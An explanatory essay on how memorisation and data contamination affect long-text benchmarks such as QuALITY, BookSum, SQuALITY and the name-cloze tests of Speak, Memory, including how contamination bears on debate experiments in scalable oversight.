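DeBERTaV3-large scored 43.3 per cent when it saw only the questions and options, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. It scored just 12 points higher when it also saw passages from the text. A test without the text is called a question-only baseline. It is a closed-book test in which the model may first train on similar questions.

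It would be easy to conclude that the model remembered some of the stories, but the way it was trained suggests otherwise. The researchers first trained it on RACE, a set of about 88,000 multiple-choice questions from school reading tests. At that stage it scored 36.5 per cent on QuALITY's test questions without the texts. Further training on QuALITY's own training questions raised this to 43.3 per cent. The training questions concern different texts from the test questions, and mostly come from different writers, so they could not have taught the model what happens in the test stories. It was already used to the four-option format from RACE. The likeliest explanation is that it learned what right and wrong answers tend to look like. (The gain was smaller on the development questions, at about three points.)

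One of the *Slate* questions shows how this can work. It asks why the author tells a story about his vehicle, and the options are:

- to talk about how fast he drives
- to make a point about what has the most impact on the economy
- to talk about safe driving speeds
- to make a point about how many different things affect the unemployment rate

Journalists usually tell such stories to make a point, so a guesser can discard the two options about driving and has an even chance with the other two. The second option is correct. Wrong options are hard to write because they have to be false but plausible. QuALITY's writers avoided one common flaw, in which the correct option shares the most words with the text. Always picking the option with the most overlap scores only 26.6 per cent.

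The speed validation also seems to have removed some guessable questions, since the hurried workers could use the same clues. The question-only score falls to 38.2 per cent on HARD questions, which implies about 48 per cent on the rest.

A closed-book score therefore mixes memory with guessing. Suppose that a model remembers the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the others with success rate *g*. Its closed-book score *c* is then:

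*c* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*

Solving for the remembered share gives:

*k* = (*c* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 51.3 per cent without the texts. If it guessed at random on the questions whose answers it hadn't memorised, *g* is 0.25 and it had memorised about 35 per cent of the answers. If it guessed as well as the question-only model, *g* is 0.433 and the share falls to about 14 per cent. The real share could be lower still, because GPT-4 is probably better at ruling out implausible options than a small model from 2021. The leaderboard also gives an "SAT-style" score, which subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer. This is the same formula with *g* fixed at 0.25, so it corrects for random guessing but not for clues in the options.

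### What obscurity protects

Few critics or students have written about minor science-fiction stories from the 1950s, so a model has little chance to learn their plots from commentary. Yang and colleagues wanted texts that models did not already know, so they tested whether QuALITY's were obscure enough by comparing models' scores with and without the text. They added the title and author to each question so that a model could identify the work. GPT-4 scored 51.3 per cent without the text and 86.1 per cent with it, and GPT-3.5 scored 44.8 and 72.6 per cent. They concluded that the texts were obscure enough. Access to the text made far more difference here than access to *Les Misérables* did for Gemini in the experiment by Bohnet and colleagues, although that experiment used a different kind of question.

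The stories are little known, but they are on Project Gutenberg, so they can still end up in training data. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) thought it likely that GPT-4's training data contained them. However, Yang and colleagues deliberately contaminated a model and found that training on a story does not guarantee that the model can answer questions about it.

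"Synthetic continued pretraining" describes further training of Llama 3 8B, a small open model that scored 39.5 per cent without the texts, on 265 of QuALITY's texts, about 1.3 million tokens. Its closed-book score fell slightly. GPT-4 then listed the people, places and ideas in each text and wrote about how pairs and triples of them were related, producing 455 million tokens, about 350 times the length of the originals. Training the original model on this material instead raised its closed-book score to 56.2 per cent. The original model scored 60.4 per cent when it could search the texts for relevant passages, only about four points more than the contaminated model scored from memory.

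*SPA* (2026), a paper on teaching models the content of new documents, reports a similar gain, from 39.3 to 57.0 per cent, with material written by a cheaper model. With 27 million tokens of this material, roughly 20 times the length of the texts, the score had already reached 52.3 per cent.

Training on the original texts resembles source-text contamination, while training on the generated material resembles commentary contamination. Only the generated material helped the model, which supports the choice of stories that nobody discusses. But the experiment used one small model, and Yang and colleagues suspect that heavy training on such a narrow set of texts may have harmed its general command of English, which would hide any knowledge it gained. Larger models may also retain more from the same text.

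Yang and colleagues weakened the protection by publishing the material generated in their experiment. Stories that had almost no commentary now have an average of about 1.7 million tokens each, freely available to anyone assembling a training corpus. The experiment's 265 texts and 4,609 questions match the combined size of QuALITY's training and development portions, so the 116 test texts were apparently not included.

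The test portion is also better protected against test-item contamination, because Pang and colleagues released its questions but not its answers. Researchers must submit their models' choices to the leaderboard to get a score. The answers to the other 4,609 questions, 68 per cent of the total, are public. Many later experiments use these questions because they can be marked without a submission. A recent model's high score on them could partly result from having the answers in its training data, however obscure the stories are.

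### Debates about a hidden story

Researchers also use QuALITY to study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One proposal, from 2018, is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. The hope is that lies are easier to expose than to defend. To test this, researchers need debaters who know something the judge does not, which they can arrange by showing a QuALITY story only to the debaters.

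Michael and colleagues tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, most of them from New York University's debate team. They took HARD questions about Gutenberg stories and reduced the options for each to the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Each debater defended one answer and could show the judge short quotations, which the software confirmed were genuine. Judges chose correctly 84 per cent of the time, although they saw only 3.5 per cent of the story on average. When they instead heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half of the time, they chose correctly 74 per cent of the time.

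This design works only if the judge doesn't know the story. Michael and colleagues asked judges at the start of each debate how likely each answer was, and in 91 per cent of debates the judges put the chances between 45 and 55 per cent. The researchers warned that this might not carry over to AI judges, which could draw on their memory of the story instead of the debate. Such memories would do no harm in AI debaters, since they have the text anyway.

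Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used models as debaters, and both models and people as judges. They used only the Gutenberg stories so that judges could not rely on real-world knowledge. They also chose only questions that every untimed worker, but fewer than half of the timed workers, had answered correctly. To check for contamination, they included a "naive" judge, who saw only the question and the two answers.

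| Help given to the judge | Model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (question and two answers only) | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser, wrong half of the time | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | not tested |

Chance is 50 per cent here, so the model judge showed no sign of knowing the answers beforehand. If it had known some of them, the effect of debate would have been hard to interpret. Suppose a judge remembers the answers to 40 out of 100 questions and guesses the other 60. It gets 70 right with no help. If it then scores 76 after a debate, the debate has added 6 points, but a researcher who assumed the judge started from chance would think it had added 26.

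The naive judge saw neither the story's title nor its text, but a quotation in the debate might still have led it to recall the plot. The results with a single adviser make this less likely, since those judges also saw genuine quotations and scored only 54 per cent. The human results are also reassuring, because people who had almost certainly never read the stories gained 28 points from the debates.

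Those human judges are also the clearest evidence that a score above chance need not come from memory. They got 60 per cent right with no help, even though the questions were chosen to be difficult and the wrong answers to be tempting. The figure comes from only 24 questions, so it is imprecise. But if it is roughly right, people can learn a little from the wording of the answers even when, like the judges in the earlier study, they feel they have no idea.

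GPT-4 scored 51.3 per cent in the closed-book test by Yang and colleagues, where chance was 25 per cent. This is compatible with the model judge's 48 per cent because Yang and colleagues' questions included easy ones and non-fiction, came with the title and author, and had three wrong options, some of them weak. A model can therefore appear to know part of the same benchmark or none of it, depending on which questions a researcher selects and how much information the prompt includes.

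Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) later questioned whether hiding a text from the judge is a good model of the problem. They object that this limits the judge artificially, whereas future systems will probably also surpass people in reasoning and other skills. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, they ran debates on nine tasks, including QuALITY. Where the judge could not see a source text, debate made its answers more accurate than they were with no help, but no more accurate than when it could read the text. On the other tasks, such as mathematics and logic, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage. These results suggest that the clear benefits of debate on QuALITY depend on the judge not knowing the story, which makes contamination a more serious threat to these experiments.

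Researchers have continued to use the design. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes debates on QuALITY questions in which the judge sees only the transcript, and argues that this forces the judge to decide purely on the quality of the arguments. That is true only if the judge has not already learned the story or the published answers, and each new generation of models has had more opportunity to learn both. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a more cautious approach, in which the researchers measured each judge's accuracy on the relevant sub-topics before the debate.

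## BookSum and SQuALITY: found summaries and commissioned summaries

A summarisation benchmark can use existing reference summaries or pay for new ones. Kryściński, Rajani and colleagues (2021) collected summaries of classic novels from online study guides for *BOOKSUM*. A year later, Wang and colleagues paid people to summarise little-known stories for SQuALITY, which shares many of its stories with QuALITY. The study guides were free to collect, but they belonged to their publishers and had been on the web for years.

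### Novels paired with study guides

Study guides are written for students, and they usually summarise a book chapter by chapter as well as in full. The BookSum team downloaded novels, plays and stories from the American edition of Project Gutenberg and took the summaries from copies of study-guide websites in the Web Archive. They then paired the two in stages:

1. They matched books to summaries by title and checked the author's name.
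2. They split the books into chapters, by hand where a program had failed, and matched these to the guides' chapter summaries.
3. They split the chapters into paragraphs. A program that compares meanings then matched individual sentences of each chapter summary to the paragraphs they seemed to describe.

This produced 217 titles with 6,327 chapters. Several guides often cover the same classic, so there are about two summaries for each book and each chapter. Kryściński and colleagues considered this an advantage, because the guides described the same events in different words.

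| Level | Examples | Average text, in tokens | Average summary, in tokens | Best trained model, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 146,532 | 160 | 41 | 22.79 |
| Chapter | 12,630 | 5,102 | 505 | 37.51 |
| Book | 405 | 112,885 | 1,167 | 39.87 |

ROUGE-1 measures how many single words two texts share, here on a scale of 0 to 100. Long texts in the same language share many common words, so the higher score for books does not mean that they were easier to summarise. The models of 2021 could not process a whole book, so Kryściński and colleagues trained three of them on the paragraph examples and had them summarise each paragraph of a book separately. They then joined the summaries in which the model was most confident. A program that picked sentences from the book, using the reference summary as a guide, scored 46.30, not far above the joined summaries. The team called shared wording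 an inadequate measure for summaries as freely worded as these.

Human judges also rated the models' summaries from 1 to 5. For whole books, the three models scored between 3.79 and 3.95 on fluency and coherence. The judges rated relevance and factual accuracy only for summaries of paragraphs, because for longer texts they would have had to read the chapters and books. Nobody therefore checked whether the book summaries were accurate, so a model could have scored well on fluency and coherence with a smooth summary that it wrote from memory or invented.

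### Who owns a plot summary

The copyright in *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* has expired, so anyone may post the novel online or write a summary of it. But a study guide to the novel is a new work, so its publisher can hold copyright in the wording.

Kryściński and colleagues wrote that they understood their use of copyrighted material to be fair use, an exception in American copyright law, and advised other researchers to consult a lawyer. They released programs for collecting the summaries instead of the summaries, and in a legal note made users responsible for obtaining all rights to the data they collect. Wang and colleagues concluded that BookSum "cannot be legally distributed".

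The BookSum team had already run into this problem when they could not reliably reproduce NovelChapters, an earlier dataset that also relied on study guides. They copied its statistics from the original paper instead. *CREATIVESUMM* (Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) later combined the two datasets for a public competition. Entrants received the text of each chapter but only a link to an archived web page for its summary. The organisers gathered new test material for film and television scripts but kept the existing test portion for novels, although its reference summaries came from public websites.

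Other people have posted the summaries. On Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, kmfoda's *booksum* contains the training, development and test files for the chapters. Its page displays both the open licence that Kryściński and colleagues applied to their code and their note about obtaining rights. Another copy, *BookSum Summarization Dataset Clean*, also includes the book-level summaries. A developer who collects data from the web may therefore pick up the test summaries from the study guides or from a posted test file.

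Summaries of newer novels also raise the question of whether a summary infringes the novel's copyright. In October 2025, Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, refused to dismiss authors' claims over ChatGPT's outputs. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025), he relied on two outputs about books by George R. R. Martin. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) quotes his view that such summaries were "most certainly attempts at abridgment or condensation" of copyrightable elements such as plot and characters. OpenAI had compared the outputs to summaries of news articles, which the court had earlier found not substantially similar to the originals. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had infringed copyright.

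Nobody can bring a copyright claim over a public-domain novel, so a benchmark builder needs rights only to the summary. The builder can use Wikipedia's plot summaries, whose licence allows reuse, or pay writers who agree to publication.

### One story's path through SQuALITY

"Pick A Crime", one of the science-fiction stories in SQuALITY, describes a society that has made crime almost impossible. It went through the same process as the other stories:

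1. One writer read the story and set four questions. One of these asked what the CPA is and what it does.
2. This writer and three others each answered the four questions, plus a fifth that was the same for every story: "What is the plot of the story?" Each answer had to be 75 to 500 words long, in the writer's own words.
3. Each writer reviewed the other three writers' answers, marking typos and factual errors, ranking the answers to each question and suggesting improvements.
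4. The team combined the rankings and paid bonuses according to them.

Wang and colleagues suggested question templates, such as what happens to a character, how two characters are related, or why an object matters. They also asked writers to avoid questions that required much speculation about a story's themes.

Writing took 40 to 120 minutes per story, including 20 to 40 minutes of reading. Reviewing took another 20 to 30 minutes, which was relatively quick because each reviewer had already read the story and answered the same questions.

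All four answers about the CPA describe an organisation that prevents crimes instead of punishing them, but differ in the details. Two mention its robot bartenders, which stop people from getting drunk. Another mentions clubs where children practise following criminals around. One writer mistakenly calls it the Crime Prevention Organization instead of Association.

Writers sometimes disagreed about what had happened in a story. In "Gourmet", a ship's cook called Bailey tries to make algae taste like real food. Three of the four writers describe his final steak as a successful algae dish, while the fourth thinks the story hints that it is the captain's flesh. A model summary that matched one of these interpretations would contradict the other.

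Such variety also limits the use of shared wording as a measure. On average, two answers to the same question shared 33.4 per cent of their distinct words and 8.7 per cent of their two-word sequences. Answers about different stories shared 19.7 and 2.7 per cent.

### What the summaries cost

The writers were 11 freelancers and seven undergraduates. The team hired the best third of the freelancers who completed a paid trial. Freelancers earned $13 for writing the five answers for a story and $8 for reviewing. For each question, the writer of the top-ranked answer received a bonus of $2.50, and the others received $1.25, $0.75 and $0.50. Reviewers earned $0.50 for each pair of answers they put in the same order as the combined ranking.

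Bonuses averaged $6.25 per story for writing and $5.57 for reviewing. A freelancer therefore earned about $33 for five summaries and the reviews, or a little over $6.50 per summary. The students earned $20 an hour without bonuses and cost less. Wang and colleagues put the overall cost at about $6 a summary, or around $12,000 for the 2,000 summaries of 100 stories.

Individual reviewers agreed with the combined ranking on 76 per cent of pairs, a figure inflated by counting each reviewer's own ranking towards the combined one. The disagreement suggests that choosing the best of several competent summaries is partly a matter of taste.

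In the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues reported that both groups of writers seemed to enjoy the work, which they considered a significant advantage of using popular fiction. Some freelancers still quit, and some said that other jobs paid better.

As with QuALITY, the method would be much more expensive for novels because they take longer to read. The average book in BookSum is about 22 times as long as a SQuALITY story, so at the same speed each of the four writers would need 7 to 15 hours to read it.

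### How the models compared with the writers

Wang and colleagues asked freelancers to rate summaries by two models and a person, for 100 questions about 20 stories. Three freelancers rated each summary from 1 to 100. The raters had read the stories but did not know which summaries came from models, and none rated their own work.

| Summary written by | Correctness | Coverage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
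| BART, given the start of the story | 34.8 | 15.6 | 18.1 |
| BART, given sentences relevant to the question | 45.4 | 24.3 | 27.9 |
| A person | 94.1 | 88.8 | 91.3 |

Every rater preferred the human summary on every question. The models were at a disadvantage because BART could take in only 1,024 tokens of stories that averaged about 5,200. These ratings are therefore a poor guide to the models of 2026, which can take in a whole story.

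On ROUGE-1, the better version of BART scored 41.5 and the human writers 46.6, a difference of about five points, whereas the raters had put the difference at more than 60. Wang and colleagues found practically no correlation between ROUGE and the human ratings when they looked at the model summaries alone, and using four reference summaries instead of one made no real difference. They recommended that researchers ask a few trusted people to read some of the stories and compare the summaries.

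### What publication changes

Because SQuALITY's summaries were newly written, test-item contamination was impossible until the team released them in 2022. After that, anyone could add them to a training corpus. The paper prints all four answers about the CPA. Wang, Chen and colleagues' *Dataset Card for GEM/squality* gives a single line of code that loads the dataset. In March 2023, a Hugging Face user posted a reformatted copy, pszemraj's *SQuALITY-v1.3-flat* (2023). Open licences are meant to allow such reuse, and the team had told the writers that their work would be public and available for AI development. But writing new summaries does not prevent contamination when researchers test a model trained after the summaries were released.

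SQuALITY's summaries added to the commentary on little-discussed stories, as did the material that Yang and colleagues generated from QuALITY's texts. "Pick A Crime", for example, now has four plot summaries and 16 answers to more specific questions. If a story appears in both SQuALITY and QuALITY, these summaries and answers could help a model even with QuALITY's test questions, whose answers are private.

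BookSum's summaries were already on the web when the team collected them, so there was never a period when they were kept out of reach of training data. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the opening words of some of BookSum's reference summaries, and it completed several of them. They also noted that *Speak, Memory* had found that the books GPT-4 had memorised best included some from BookSum's test and development sets, such as *Huckleberry Finn* and *The Picture of Dorian Gray*.

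Chang and colleagues instead bought 100 books published within the previous year. They found online reviews of the books but no summaries, and reviewers generally avoid giving away the plot. Copyright prevented them from sharing the books. They also had no reference summaries, so they hired people to read GPT-4's summaries and mark anything confusing, such as a character who appeared without explanation. The annotators did not read the books, which averaged 190,000 tokens, so the study measured whether the summaries made sense but not whether they were accurate.

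### How a remembered plot helps

A model that remembers the outline of a novel can use it to write most of a summary, whereas a remembered fact may help with only one question about the book. In *Great Expectations*, Pip helps an escaped convict, later comes into money, believes that Miss Havisham is his benefactor and discovers that it was the convict. Any study guide contains these events, and a good summary has to include them. A reader therefore cannot tell from a fluent and accurate summary whether the model read the novel it was given or repeated what it learned in training.

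SQuALITY's narrower questions make an outline less useful. One question calls for a description of the equipment used throughout the story "Tolliver's Orbit". The answers mention spacesuits, an airtight tractor, and a lighter used to soften a plastic door. A general plot summary would probably leave out most of these details.

Researchers disagree about which kinds of prior exposure count as contamination. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define it as any leak of information that points to the correct output. By this definition, training on a different summary of the same book is contamination, but training on the book alone is not, because the book is the input to the task. They still expect training on the book to raise scores. The distinction suits summarisation better than question answering, since a novel contains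 the answers to many questions about it but not its own summary. However, a model that had memorised the novel could summarise it without using the copy in the prompt.

To test how much contamination helps, they also gave GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, extra training on the test documents and summaries from three datasets of news articles and chat conversations. This generally improved its scores, but extra training on similar documents from outside the test improved them about as much. The model seems to have benefited more from practising the task than from memorising particular summaries. Training on the summaries alone made it worse than no extra training. A much larger model may behave differently, as GPT-4 did when it completed BookSum's reference summaries.

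Checks for copied wording can miss a remembered plot. *NexusSum* (2025), which describes a system for summarising long narratives, compared a Mistral model's summaries with BookSum's references. It found an overlap of 2 per cent for four-word sequences and 0.15 per cent for eight-word sequences, and concluded that contamination was negligible. But in SQuALITY, two people who answered the same question about the same story shared only 0.8 per cent of their four-word sequences. Even if the two studies counted overlap differently, people who know the same plot can clearly describe it in different words, and so can a model that learned it from a study guide. Low overlap is good evidence against recitation, but it doesn't show whether the model already knew the story.

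### Tracing summaries back to chapters

In *Attention Flows*, Hicke and colleagues examined which parts of a novel each summary covered, rather than how it was worded. Their 150 novels include those in BookSum, but they used Wikipedia's plot summaries as the human-written summaries for comparison. Wikipedia articles have many contributors, so the results would not depend on one person's style.

Each of the nine models summarised every novel twice with the full text and twice with only the title and author. In each pair, one prompt also included Wikipedia's guidelines for writing plot summaries. This produced 5,400 summaries.

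The researchers then matched each sentence of each summary to the chapters it described. Two experts did this by hand for four novels to create a standard for testing automatic methods. Methods that compared vocabulary or general meaning had F1 scores of 22 and 25 out of 100, while the best language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 88. For the full set, the team used GPT-OSS 120B, a cheaper open model that scored 80. They gave it the whole summary with one chapter at a time.

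The table compares Wikipedia's summaries with the models' average results for the prompts without guidelines.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Models with the full text | Models with title and author only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters that no sentence described | 22% | 27% | 42% |
| Sentences that matched no chapter | 9% | 5% | 23% |
| Summary sentences per chapter | 2.57 | 2.54 | 1.60 |
| Agreement with the order of the chapters (1 is perfect) | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
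| Average position in the book (0 is the start, 1 the end) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Without the text, the models left out more of each novel and followed its order less closely. Almost a quarter of their sentences matched nothing in the book, and Hicke and colleagues found that the smaller models in particular invented events. The unmatched sentences on Wikipedia often gave background instead, such as the year in which a novel is set.

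The researchers concluded that models do use a text when given it, and the difference between the two columns supports this. But about three quarters of the sentences written from the title and author alone matched at least one chapter, so the models had also memorised a good deal.

The strongest models could do more from memory than the averages suggest. Across all four prompts, only 6 per cent of GPT-5.4's sentences matched no chapter. GPT-5.4 wrote half of its summaries without the text, but even if every unmatched sentence came from that half, about seven in eight of the sentences there would have matched the book. It also skipped 17 per cent of chapters, fewer than Wikipedia's contributors did. Some matches may be loose or mistaken, but a user who received a summary written from memory would have little reason to suspect that the model had not been given the novel.

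The models' emphasis on endings is a clearer sign that they used the text. Wikipedia's summaries covered the parts of a novel fairly evenly, but most models wrote disproportionately about the end when given the full text, and larger models did so more strongly. This emphasis largely disappeared when they were given only the title and author, so it seems to come from how models process a long input rather than from memorised plot details.

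Hicke and colleagues also examined the attention weights of Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model. These weights govern how strongly each part of the input influences the next token. In 63 per cent of cases, the chapter with the most attention was one that the sentence described. The share varied greatly between novels. For *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, it was 86 per cent with one prompt and 95 per cent with the other. For *Rookwood*, which has 51, it was 25 and 33 per cent. A model that describes one chapter while attending mostly to another could be relying on memory, on what it has already written, or on related passages elsewhere, and the experiment does not distinguish between these.

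All 150 novels have Wikipedia summaries, so the set included no books that the models were unlikely to know. Such books would have helped show how much prior knowledge contributes when a model also has the text.

### When memory beats the full text

In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 25 famous public-domain works, from *The Iliad* to *Mrs. Dalloway*, and compared the summaries written from memory with those written from the full text. They adapted the procedure from *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025), in which models summarised books only from memory.

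For each book, each model wrote five summaries from memory and five from the text. A model judge compared every summary from memory with every summary from the text, making 25 comparisons. It gave 1 point if the summary from memory was more complete, −1 if the other was, and 0 for a tie, so a book's total could range from −25 to 25. Both models served as judges, in case either favoured its own work.

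On average, both judges preferred summaries written from the full text, for both models, and many books scored below −20. But Gemini's summaries of *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* scored between 19 and 25, because the judges almost always preferred the versions written from memory. *Ulysses* also had positive scores in most cases, and *The Count of Monte Cristo* scored above 20 for some combinations of writer and judge.

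Fu and colleagues suggest that very long, poetic or complicated works are hard to summarise from the text, whereas a model can draw on summaries that people have already written. *The Count of Monte Cristo* has almost half a million words, and a model may lose track of the middle. Some of the summaries of *The Divine Comedy* that Gemini wrote from the text were also incomplete. Gemini tended to go through works section by section, and the poem has many sections.

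The instructions show how hard it is to separate reading from memory. For the summaries from the text, Fu and colleagues left out the title and author and told the models not to use prior knowledge. But a model can easily recognise *Hamlet* from its text, and nobody could check whether it had followed the instruction. For the summaries from memory, they had to specify the original book, not a film or television adaptation. A scene found only in a film would be good evidence that the model had used its memory if it appeared in a summary supposedly based on the full text.

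The judges saw the two summaries but not the book, and had to decide which summary contained more of the story. An invented event could therefore count in a summary's favour unless the judge knew it was false. The researchers read some of the summaries of the four exceptional works and generally agreed with the judges, but did not report a systematic check for accuracy.

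## Speak, Memory: which novels GPT-4 recognised

Gemini could summarise *Hamlet* better from memory than from the text, but a model will not have memorised every old book that well. To judge how far memory might raise a score, researchers need to measure how well a model has memorised each book. Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) made the first broad measurement of this kind for fiction in *Speak, Memory*. They are a different group from the BooookScore team and work in cultural analytics, the computational study of literature and culture. They worried that scholars would test GPT-4 on novels it had memorised and then trust its results on novels it had not.

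### Guessing a hidden name

The researchers hid a character's name in a short passage and asked the model to supply it, a task they called name cloze. (A cloze test asks people to fill in missing words.) One passage, from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, describes a man and his family going to their farm after heavy rain, with seed-yams, hoes and machetes, to begin planting. GPT-4 correctly gave the man's missing name, "Okonkwo".

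The test worked the same way for every book:

1. A program searched the book for passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one character's name and no other names of any kind.
2. The researchers picked 100 of these passages at random, and left out any book that had fewer.
3. They told the model that it had seen the passage in its training data, and that it had to guess a one-word name even if it was unsure.
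4. The book's score was the percentage of names that the model got right.

Without other names, a passage contains few clues to the answer. One of the researchers took the test without looking anything up and scored 0 per cent. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the dataset, would have scored 0.6 per cent. But the human score comes from only one person, and a reader who knew *Things Fall Apart* well might recognise Okonkwo from the mention of yams.

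Chang and colleagues tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which then ran on the older GPT-3.5, on the same 57,100 passages from 571 works of fiction dating from 1749 to 2020. The tests cost about $400. The 91 novels from before 1923 came from Project Gutenberg. For the rest, the team bought printed copies and scanned them.

### Which books GPT-4 knew

GPT-4 supplied the right name in 98 per cent of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The next highest scores were 76 per cent for the first Harry Potter novel, 74 for *The Scarlet Letter*, 72 for *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* and 70 for *Emma*. GPT-4 scored 61 per cent on *Huckleberry Finn*, which is in BookSum, and 49 per cent on *The Call of the Wild*, which is in NarrativeQA's test set.

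Most books scored far lower, as the averages for each category show.

| Category | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Novels from before 1923 | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% | 10.8% |
| Horror | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Action and spy novels | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| Mystery and crime | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Romance | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Pulitzer Prize nominees | 2.6% | 1.1% |
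| English-language fiction from outside the US and UK | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% | 1.1% |

The high average for old novels is a problem for benchmarks that use them, but it is not representative of Project Gutenberg as a whole. The 91 novels include *Emma*, *Dracula*, *Moby-Dick* and many other classics, whereas most Project Gutenberg books have few readers today.

The researchers also tested BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, which scored close to zero on almost every book. The exception was *Fifty Shades of Grey*, at 13 per cent. BERT's developers had trained it partly on BookCorpus, supposedly a collection of free books by unpublished writers, but Chang and colleagues found the novel in a copy of BookCorpus. This is good evidence that an unusually high score can indicate that a book was in a model's training data.

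When GPT-4 or ChatGPT got a name wrong, it was much more likely to give one typical of the books it had memorised most than one typical of the books it had memorised least. Memorisation can therefore lower a score as well as raise it, if a model answers a question about an obscure novel with a character from a famous one.

### Copies on the web

To find out why the models recognised some books better than others, Chang and colleagues took one ten-word sequence from each of ten random passages in every book. They counted exact matches on Google and Bing and in two training corpora, the Pile and C4 (a large collection of web pages). Google returned an average of 2,590 results per sequence for *Alice*, 1,100 for *Huckleberry Finn* and 279 for *Anne of Green Gables*.

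They then ranked the books by number of matches and by GPT-4's name-cloze score, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.70 and 0.84 for books from before 1928, depending on the source, and between 0.21 and 0.41 for later books. The researchers attributed the lower correlation partly to there being fewer copies of the later books online.

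Many of the matches for copyrighted books were quotations in reviews on Goodreads and Amazon, or on study sites such as LitCharts and Quizlet. A study guide that quotes a novel can therefore cause both commentary contamination and source-text contamination.

Chang and colleagues suspect that a book's popularity explains both how many copies are online and how well the models memorised it, so these correlations do not prove that web copies caused the memorisation. *Moby-Dick* is widely read, so it has many copies online, but it is also in many libraries, may appear several times in a training corpus, and appears in academic articles that search engines do not index. A benchmark builder can still use the number of web matches as a warning sign, even if the model learned the book from another source.

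A book's popularity probably matters mostly because it determines how much of its text is in a model's training data. *Hubble* (2025) reports that models memorised passages from popular and unpopular Gutenberg books about equally well when researchers themselves inserted the passages into the training data.

A model may not need the full text to do well at name cloze. In *Remember to Forget*, Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024) repeated the test with open models, including OLMo 7B, whose developers published its training data and versions of the model saved throughout training. OLMo's scores on two old novels, *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Mysteries of Udolpho*, rose noticeably towards the end of training, when it had probably reached the collections of complete books. Its score on J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Silmarillion*, which is in copyright, was above zero early on and changed little, possibly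 because the model had picked up scattered quotations throughout training. This evidence is tentative because the test covered only four books and the scores were very low.

### What a correct name shows

Zhang and colleagues found the same general pattern as the 2023 study, with models scoring highest on old novels, science fiction and fantasy. However, the open models averaged under 1 per cent and scored close to zero on most books. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model can supply a correct name without remembering the passage.

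Some passages contain words that identify the book. "Muggles" stayed in the Harry Potter passages because it isn't a name, and the program meant to exclude other names missed some, including "Hogwarts" and "Voldemort". A model that recognises the book can then guess the main character, who was the right answer 29 per cent of the time, much higher than GPT-4's average of 6.8 per cent across all the books.

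ChatGPT's answers for *The Silmarillion* suggest that it was guessing in this way. "Melkor" was the right answer for eight passages, but ChatGPT never gave it. It answered "Aragorn" four times, although this was never correct. Aragorn is a hero of Tolkien's better-known *The Lord of the Rings*.

A high score is therefore better evidence that a model recognises a book than that it has memorised the wording. The difference matters a great deal in a copyright dispute but less for a benchmark because, as Chang and colleagues point out, familiarity alone is enough to contaminate a test.

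Other methods rely less on characters' names. Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten tokens from a book and checked how many of the next ten it reproduced. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.005 on the control, an unpublished Chinese novel in machine translation, and at least 0.038 on each of the four published books. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that can hide any surprising word, such as "loam" in a sentence about soft ground, so it works on passages without characters. Reproducing long passages is a much harder test. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that most models have not memorised most books, with some notable exceptions.

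### When recognising a book helps

A model might recognise a novel and still have to read it to do a particular task. Chang and colleagues tested this on two tasks, each time comparing the 10% of books with the highest GPT-4 name-cloze scores to the 10% with the lowest. They used one random 250-word passage per book, or about 57 per group.

The first task was to give the year the book was first published. The second was to estimate how much time passes in the story during the passage. People who did not know which group a passage came from also made these time estimates, and the researchers measured how closely GPT-4's ranking of the passages agreed with theirs.

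| Task | Best-known books | Least-known books |
|---|---|---|
| Publication year, GPT-4's average error | 0.6 years | 14.5 years |
| Publication year, ChatGPT's average error | 3.3 years | 29.8 years |
| Story time, GPT-4's correlation with people, top and bottom tenths | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Story time, GPT-4's correlation with people, top and bottom fifths | 0.47 | 0.46 |

GPT-4 dated familiar books much more accurately than unfamiliar ones. Clues in a book's language, such as a mention of an aeroplane, may narrow its date to a few decades, but they can hardly explain GPT-4's average error of only seven months on the famous ones. It almost certainly recognised those books and recalled when they came out.

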